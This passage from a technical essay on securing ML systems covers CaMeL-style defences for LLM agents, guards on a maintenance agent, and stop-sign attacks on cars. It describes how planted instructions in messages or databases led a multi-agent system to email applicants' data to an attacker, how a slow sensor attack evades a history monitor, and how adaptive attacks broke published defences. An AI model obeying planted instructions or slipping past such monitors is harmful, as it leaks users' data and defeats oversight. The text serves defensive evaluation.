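But a hostile message can still change the data. If it gives a false new address for Bob, the quarantined model may return that address, and the program will send the text there. Only the policy can prevent this. A policy that rejects every recipient taken from a message would stop the attack, but it would also block the task when the messages are genuine, because the owner asked the agent to find the address in them. The agent could ask the owner to confirm the address, but the owner would then have to answer one more question.

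*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that includes prompt injections, with task performance comparable to that of other systems. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, report that it completed 77% of the tasks. The defence probably lowers the completion rate by less than 23 percentage points, because an unprotected agent also fails some tasks. Some requests do not suit the design at all. If the owner writes "do whatever my accountant's message asks", the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the message.

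CaMeL applies its policies to one action at a time. These policies can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as "close every ticket that you open", and they may stop a program halfway through its work. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the entire program against such rules before it runs. If the check finds a path through the program that breaks a rule, the privileged model can use that path to repair its plan. The check catches unsafe plans before they do anything that would need undoing, but it may also reject some safe plans.

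### Three protected agents and one leak

Protecting each agent separately does not necessarily protect the group. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague.

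The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the instruction as untrusted data, and their programs didn't change. But the coordinator then included the summary, with the instruction in it, in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats such requests as trusted, so its privileged model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker's address.

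Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data. On a benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it may understate the risk from attacks aimed at the gap, such as the one on the applicants' data. The fix reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

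### Checking an agent against physics

A rule about where data came from doesn't test whether a number is plausible. Arunkumar and colleagues studied a language-model agent that schedules machine maintenance. A neural network uses sensor readings to predict how many more operating cycles a machine will last. The agent combines this prediction with documents such as repair manuals, then orders immediate maintenance or an inspection, or takes no action. An attacker can therefore disturb the sensor readings, plant text in the documents, or both.

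ConfGuard adds two checks. A history check compares each prediction of a machine's remaining life with recent predictions for the same machine. Remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the machine runs, so a person makes the decision if the predictions differ too much. A decision check then compares the agent's choice with a fixed rule based on the prediction and its margin of error, about 28 cycles either way. The rule requires immediate maintenance if the top of that range is below 25 cycles, no action if the bottom is above 60, and an inspection otherwise.

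For example, a prediction of 70 cycles gives a range from 42 to 98, so the rule requires an inspection. Suppose a forged bulletin causes the agent to order immediate replacement instead. The agent still reports the 70 cycles correctly, so a check on the number would find nothing wrong, but the decision check rejects the order. The agent gets one more try, and if that fails too, a person decides.

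The researchers tested these checks on simulated jet engines and then removed each check in turn. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| | Planted text changes the urgency | Disturbed sensors | Planted text changes another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent only | 29% | 54% | 18% |
| History check only | 26% | 8% | 16% |
| Decision check only | 0% | 88% | 18% |
| Both checks | 0% | 12% | 16% |

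Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the zeros follow from their definition of success and the design of the decision check. They count a text attack as successful only if it makes the agent's decision differ from the rule, and the check rejects every such decision. The zeros therefore show that the software worked as designed in 300 attacked cases, but they do not measure how well the check resists attackers. The figures for disturbed sensors do measure resistance, because the history check can fail.

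Used alone, the decision check made sensor attacks more successful. When the disturbed readings suggested that a healthy machine was about to fail, the agent often ordered only an inspection, which did no harm. The check rejected those inspections because the rule, applied to the false prediction, required immediate maintenance, and the agent ordered that maintenance on its second try. A guard that enforces a rule on corrupted data can therefore block a harmless mistake that was protecting the system.

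A patient attacker can also get past the history check by keeping the disturbance small enough at each step that the check accepts each false prediction and uses it to judge the next. An idealised version of such an attacker could cause false alarms on 64% of the readings from healthy machines. Updating the reference history only at inspections every 25 cycles reduced this to 48%. With inspections every 50 cycles it was 66%, because the older reference no longer matched the machine's condition and the check had to accept a wider range.

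### When the guard needs learned perception

The guard on the car works because a map gives it the position of the stop line. A map can't locate many other hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, so the guard has to perceive them itself. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that guards without machine learning are easier to verify but intervene crudely, while guards with learned perception can act earlier and more smoothly but are as hard to verify as the component they protect.

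In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its sensors' classification of her kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so the software never determined where she was going. A guard that relied on the same perception output would have had the same problem, even with perfect braking rules.

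A guard with its own sensors and simpler perception could help, perhaps by keeping the car away from anything solid without identifying it. Bloomfield and Rushby think such a guard could improve safety but that this would be difficult to prove. It can also cause false alarms when its picture of the road differs from the main system's. An attacker who can place a solid object on the road may fool both systems, as in the attacks on combined cameras and lidar.

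### Triggering the fallback on purpose

Every fallback gives attackers another target. They can try to make a car's guard intervene instead of making the car miss a stop sign, for example by using fake signs to bring traffic to a standstill. This may not hurt anyone, but the cars stop providing a service. The safe state can also cause trouble for others. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency responders.

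Arunkumar and colleagues tested this kind of attack on their maintenance agent. Sensor disturbances designed to set off the history check sent 96% of decisions to a person, compared with 2.7% on undisturbed readings. They assume each referral takes a maintenance planner half an hour. At that rate, a company with 1,000 decisions a day would need about 14 hours of planners' time on a normal day and 480 hours during the attack, which is a day's work for 60 people.

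The attack is at least easy to notice, because the number of referrals jumps. The researchers suggest limiting how many referrals each machine can cause, but they did not test this. Designers would also have to decide what the agent does after reaching the limit. If it goes back to acting without a person, an attacker can use up the limit and then carry out the more harmful attack. If it stops, the attacker has shut it down. The better choice depends on whether a wrong decision does more harm than no decision.

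### Harm within the permitted actions

The last column of the ConfGuard table barely changes because neither check covers fields such as the part number or the technician's qualifications. Arunkumar and colleagues left these out deliberately, estimating that a missed engine failure would cost $50,000, while an error in one of these fields would cost $100 to $2,000 and could be corrected at the next visit. A separate monitor that tracks which values come from untrusted documents cut the success rate of such attacks from 16% to zero, but it did so by sending more decisions to a person.

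The other guards leave similar gaps. An attacker can make the stop-sign car crawl along an empty road while keeping it within its envelope. CaMeL can prevent a hostile message from making the agent send mail, but if the owner asks for a summary of the inbox, the quarantined model has to read that message. This may cause the model to leave out a warning from the bank or report a false payment deadline. The owner may then pay the wrong person, even though the agent did only what the owner requested.

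## Testing the defences and combining both methods in one requirement

Suppose the stop-sign car now has a network that resists some stickers, a detector that flags suspicious pictures, and a guard that brakes for every stop line on the map. Each part has known gaps, and the maker still has to find out how often an attack gets past all three.

### Why coverage falls short

Coverage is the probability that a tolerance mechanism works when a fault of a stated class occurs, so a coverage figure applies only to that class. A detector may catch 90% of printed stickers but none of the signs that vandals swap. Avižienis and colleagues attribute incomplete coverage either to a fault in the mechanism itself or to a wrong assumption by its designers about the faults that would occur.

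A programmer who enters the guard's braking delay as 0.05 seconds instead of 0.5 introduces a fault that makes the guard brake too late. Designers can also make wrong assumptions about how parts fail. They might assume that a broken satellite receiver goes silent when it actually reports a position 50 metres off, or that two cameras fail independently when one sticker fools both.

Testing the guard against its specification can expose a programming mistake, but not a faulty assumption in the specification itself. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute modern aircraft accidents to flawed safety requirements, not to failures to verify that systems met them. In the two 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

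### How a wrong assumption limits redundancy

Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restates an idea from a 1992 paper. The assumption coverage of an assumption *X* is the probability that *X* holds in the real system. For the car,

P(stops) = P(stops | *X*) × P(*X*) + ε

Here ε stands for the cases where *X* is false and the car stops anyway. Engineers have no grounds for counting on those cases, so they can claim a reliability of at most P(*X*), however good the mechanism is.

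Powell's example is a group of computers on a ten-hour mission. Each computer fails about once in five years. If a failed computer always goes silent, two computers are enough to tolerate one failure and three are enough to tolerate two. If a failed computer may send arbitrary wrong messages, the group needs four computers to tolerate even one failure. The table gives approximate probabilities of system failure for this set-up.

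| Share of failures that are silent | Two computers, design assumes silence | Three computers, design assumes silence | Four computers, no such assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 in a million | 6.8 in a million | 0.31 in a million |
| 99.9% | 0.51 in a million | 0.68 in a million | 0.31 in a million |
| 99.9999% | 0.05 in a million | 0.0007 in a million | 0.31 in a million |

In the top row, the third computer makes the system less reliable because it adds a machine that can fail in a way the design doesn't handle. In the bottom row, the four-computer system is the worst of the three because it has more machines that can fail and guards against something that almost never happens. Powell concludes that a broader assumption raises assumption coverage but doesn't necessarily make the system more dependable.

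Engineers can estimate the share of silent failures from maintenance records. They have no such records for the assumption that stickers cover at most a tenth of the sign, and an attacker who learns of that limit can print a larger sticker. PatchCleanser's proof determines the first factor for the pictures it certifies, but not P(*X*). To defend the assumption, the maker needs a reason why larger stickers are hard to use, perhaps that road crews quickly replace a visibly covered sign. The maker also needs a second mechanism for the days before the sign is replaced.

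### Measuring coverage is forecasting

Engineers usually measure coverage by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and counting how many the mechanism handles. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) combines such measurements with a model of how faults occur to estimate the dependability of the whole system. This applies fault forecasting to a tolerance mechanism, as Avižienis and colleagues call for. They add that coverage drastically influences any forecast for a fault-tolerant system. Evaluating the guard and forecasting the car's failure rate therefore depend on each other.

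Injection saves a lot of time. By the 3/*n* rule, if the detector catches all of 300 independent test stickers, that supports the claim that it catches more than 99% of such stickers. A test fleet on ordinary roads might never encounter 300 hostile stickers.

The result depends on the mix of faults. Cukier, Arlat and Powell (1998), in *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection*, divide the possible faults into groups and sample each group separately. Suppose the detector catches 99% of stickers in daylight and 80% at dusk, and a tenth of approaches happen at dusk. The weighted average is 97.1%, which would be the right figure if stickers appeared at random. An attacker who knows the weakness will choose a sign that most cars pass at dusk, so the maker should also report the 80% figure for dusk.

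For these tests, the team has to inject faults into the learned component as well as alter pictures. Dario and colleagues point out that most faults in a learned component don't correspond directly to particular inputs, and that no input can represent some of them. For example, the team has to flip a bit in the memory that holds the weights to find out how the car responds.

False alarms are also hard to count. When the monitor triggers braking and no crash follows, the braking may have been needless or may have prevented a crash. *Physical AI*, a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns against treating an alarm as false merely because the intervention worked, and asks for separate evidence of whether a failure was coming. Engineers can get that evidence in a simulator by running each drive without the monitor and then replaying it with the monitor on.

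*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for evaluating a monitor: the safety it adds, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost by using it. The added safety can be negative, since a monitor that triggers hard braking for no reason may cause more crashes than it prevents.

### Thirteen defences that had passed their own tests

Fault injection uses faults that the testers thought of in advance, but an attacker will design new ones to get past the defence. In 2017, hardly any researchers tested their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then got around all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from leading conferences. Most of these defences gave no more protection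 than an ordinary network.

The original tests had often reused an attack built to break an earlier defence. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. This makes gradients useless, but an attacker can still use the network's scores or labels.

Against detectors, Tramèr and colleagues often used a different method. They altered the attack picture until it produced activations in an inner layer of the network similar to those of an ordinary picture from another class. In the car, such a picture would get past an activation monitor.

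Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. No single attack worked on every defence, so they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. They don't dismiss the ideas behind the thirteen defences, some of which might help in another form. In 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attacks also defeated many published defences for language models.

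### A test procedure

For the car, these lessons lead to a procedure with five steps.

1. Fix the threat model before testing. The maker writes down what the attacker knows, may change and can spend, so that nobody can later explain away a successful attack as unrealistic.
2. Inject faults into each mechanism. The team tries stickers, glare, wrong map entries, lost sensor signals and corrupted weights, and records coverage for each class.
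3. Attack the whole car with knowledge of every layer. The attackers look for one sticker that makes the network return the wrong label, keeps the detector quiet and works at a junction where the guard does badly. If one layer matters most, they concentrate on it.
4. Report the effort. The report gives hours, skills, computing time and number of tries, and it includes the attacks that failed, which show what the team has already ruled out.
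5. Repeat the tests after every change to the network, the detector, the guard or the map.

The third step can use up most of the budget because it requires people who are skilled at breaking systems and have time to study the design. A maker that updates its software every month will be most tempted to skip the fifth step.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose a vehicle approaches stop signs with hostile stickers 1,000 times, and the network misreads the sign 600 times. The detector misses 10% of those misreadings, which leaves 60. Containment, which here means the guard and everything else that limits the harm, fails in 5% of those 60 cases. The attack therefore succeeds 3 times in 1,000, or 0.3% of the time.

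Suppose the attacker redesigns the sticker to evade the detector, which then misses 70% of the misread signs. Containment then has to handle 420 approaches, and it fails on 21 of them, or 2.1% of all approaches. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the attacker goes further.

| | Fixed attack | Adapted to the detector | Defeats network and detector | Also avoids mapped signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
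| Network misreads the sign | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Detector misses the attack | 10% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Containment fails | 5% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Car fails to stop | 0.3% | 2.1% | 5% | 100% |

The multiplication is correct only because each rate applies to the cases that got past the layers before it. Write *N* for "the network misreads the sign", *D* for "the detector misses the attack" and *C* for "containment fails". Then

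P(car fails to stop) = P(*N*) × P(*D* | *N*) × P(*C* | *N* and *D*)

Suppose separate teams had instead measured each layer on all 1,000 attacks, and found 600 misread signs, 100 missed alarms and 50 containment failures. All 50 containment failures might occur in attacks that also beat the other two layers, in which case the car would fail in 5% of attacks. It is also possible that no attack would beat all three layers, and the car would never fail. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.3% again, but that figure now assumes that the layers fail independently, even though the attacker is looking for attacks that beat all three.

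### A safer controller that made the car less safe

The rates can also change without an attacker. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate monitor, which used laser measurements to brake for obstacles. They saved the controller at five stages of training and tested each version with the same monitor on 2,400 drives. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

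| | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic, second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.12 |
| Normal traffic, fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.12 |
| Twice the vehicles, second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Twice the vehicles, fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

After extra training, the controller avoided many of the situations that the monitor handled well, and the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. In heavier traffic, the car crashed 18% more often with the better controller. An engineer who reused the monitor's coverage from the second version for the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

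Terrosi and colleagues call the idea of assessing the two parts separately "illusory" and recommend testing the whole system after every change. Their simulated car was far worse than any real one, and they present the result as proof that the effect exists, without claiming it is common. The result is still a good reason not to skip the fifth step of the procedure.

Multiplying probabilities is easier to justify when the guard is simple enough that it may contain no faults. *Reasoning about the Reliability* analyses pairs of a complex channel A and a simpler channel B, using the probability that B is imperfect in place of B's failure rate. Whether B contains a fault doesn't vary from one input to the next, so for given values of the two probabilities, "A fails" and "B is imperfect" are independent. If the network misreads 60% of attacked signs and the engineers put the chance of any fault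 in the guard at 2%, the chance of failure on such a sign is at most 1.2%. If the attacker fools the network every time, this bound rises to 2% and depends only on the guard. That 2% has to include the chance that the map is wrong.

### A requirement that names the attacker

The maker can't turn the 2.1% into crashes per year without knowing how many people will attack its cars. A requirement can avoid the need for the number of attackers by limiting the harm that an attacker with stated means can cause. Other industries already do something similar. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the "design basis" of a nuclear plant, which is the worst conditions its engineers commit to handling, and the "design basis threats" of the financial sector. The requirement for the car might read as follows.

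- The attacker has copies of the network, the detector and the guard's software, and can spend 500 hours and make 10,000 tries on a test car.
- The attacker may cover up to a tenth of a permanent, mapped stop sign with stickers, but can't alter the map or the car.
- On approaches to a sign with the best sticker that this attacker finds, the car fails to stop at most once in 100.

The limit of one miss in 100,000 ordinary signs still applies alongside this requirement, as does a limit on needless braking. Without the braking limit, the maker could meet the requirement with a car that hardly moves. Roadworks signs need a separate provision, such as the speed cap of 30 km/h.

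At 2.1%, the car fails this requirement. If the network and detector stay as they are, the car can reach 1% only if containment fails in at most 1% ÷ (0.6 × 0.7), or about 2.4%, of the cases that reach it. A cautious maker would assume that the attacker will eventually defeat both other layers, and would require containment alone to meet the 1% limit.

To check the limit, the test team could drive 1,000 independent approaches to a sign bearing the most effective sticker it has found. If the car fails to stop on four or fewer, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate for that sticker is below 1%. A car with a true failure rate of 0.3% would pass this test about four times in five, and one with a rate of 2.1% would almost never pass.

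The test can't rule out that another team would find a better sticker. If five independent teams each spend the full 500 hours and none finds a sticker that breaks the limit, the maker can only be 95% confident that fewer than 45% of such teams would succeed. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 unsuccessful teams. For this part of the claim, the maker has to rely mostly on an argument about the design, for instance that the guard doesn't use the network's label.

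For the mailbox agent, the requirement should cover all of an attacker's attempts together. Suppose it allows a stranger who can send 3,000 messages at most a 1% chance of making the agent leak private mail. If the attempts were independent, each message could have at most about a 1 in 300,000 chance of success. A team could hardly confirm so low a rate by testing, so the designers would do better to reduce the number of messages a stranger can send or to hold outgoing mail for the owner's approval.

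### What would withdraw the claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets such a requirement. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that links the two. In their templates for assurance cases about autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) add "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt its support. The maker of the car could list the following defeaters in advance.

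| Discovery | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a sticker within the limits that works on 5% of approaches | The claim is false, and the maker withdraws it |
| The test team never had the detector's code | The tests don't support the claim, and the team repeats them |
| The maker retrains the network | The old results no longer apply until the team has tested the new car |
| A free program cuts the work on a known attack from 2,000 hours to 50 | An attack that was outside the limits is now inside them |

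Such a list keeps the maker from defending the claim by quietly narrowing it. After withdrawing a claim, the maker must still decide what to do with cars already on the road. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend comparing the risk of an update with the risk of leaving the system as it is, and trying changes on part of the fleet first.

### How far to trust the component

Engineers can follow two strategies within the budget, and they disagree about which deserves more effort. They can assume the worst about the network and rely entirely on the components around it, or they can try to show that the network itself can be trusted to some degree.

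Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for the first, which they call "safe use of AI" as opposed to "safe AI". Their main reason is that nobody knows exactly how a trained network works. They add that a language model has a huge number of defects that are each rare, so further training will never remove them all. Their 2024 paper likens relying on red teaming and fine-tuning to letting the fox guard the henhouse. The thirteen broken defences support their argument, since nearly all had passed tests that their developers considered demanding.

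*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany, sets out the other view in detail. Developers can use it to make an application trustworthy, and auditors can use it to check that they have done so. For each area of risk, developers analyse the risk, set objectives with criteria for meeting them, and document what they have done about the data, the AI component, its place in the larger system, and its operation. The areas include robustness, the interception of errors inside the model, and the model's estimates of its own uncertainty.

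Several arguments favour this approach. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a car that overlooks pedestrians because of noise in the image, and a guard cannot use a map to locate them. They also mention unfair treatment of job applicants. A guard that checks one decision at a time may find nothing wrong with any single rejection, because the unfairness appears only in the pattern of decisions. Someone therefore has to examine the model and its data. A better component also needs fewer interventions, each of which delays a journey or interrupts an owner.

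A more ambitious proposal, known as Guaranteed Safe AI, would combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier to give quantitative guarantees about a system's behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this covers only three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system and leaves out explicit hazard analysis, where they see many of the hardest problems.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans imply. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit, and that many guards need learned perception themselves. In simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, the guard's coverage depended on which mistakes the controller still made, which is evidence against the hope that a guard makes the component's behaviour unimportant. The two sides still dispute how much credit an engineer may take for the component. Entering 100% for the network's failure rate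 in the budget gives it no credit, while entering 60% gives it some, based on tests that a better attacker could overturn.

The engineer doesn't need to give any credit for a stop sign on the map, because a simple guard is sufficient, but has to give some for a pedestrian in the road. The mailbox agent involves both cases, since conventional software can block an outgoing message but can't determine whether a summary is honest.

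### What the law and the standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act calls for elements of both methods in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires a risk management process in which providers estimate and evaluate foreseeable risks. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the system should be resilient to errors and faults. The data-security company Securiti notes that providers may achieve this resilience with redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans. Article 15 also requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" adversarial examples, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

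These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products already covered by EU safety law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A maker first has to establish whether its system is high-risk. Cars have their own approval rules, and an agent that sorts one person's mail may not be high-risk.

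Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a number. It leaves the development of benchmarks and measurement methods to the Commission and its partners. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses how hard the provisions may be to implement in light of machine-learning research. A provider whose requirement specifies an attacker, a limit and a test could at least define what "appropriate" means for its product.

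For road vehicles, the more specific document is ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence. Slides from a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing, IFIP (2024), list the questions the document was meant to address: how to reduce the impact of AI errors, how far to reduce uncertainty, which safety metrics to measure, and what numerical values to accept. The first is about fault tolerance and the others are mostly about forecasting. None of them mentions an attacker, so a car maker that starts from them still has to add a threat model. The attack paths and feasibility ratings of ISO/SAE 21434 are the natural source for it.
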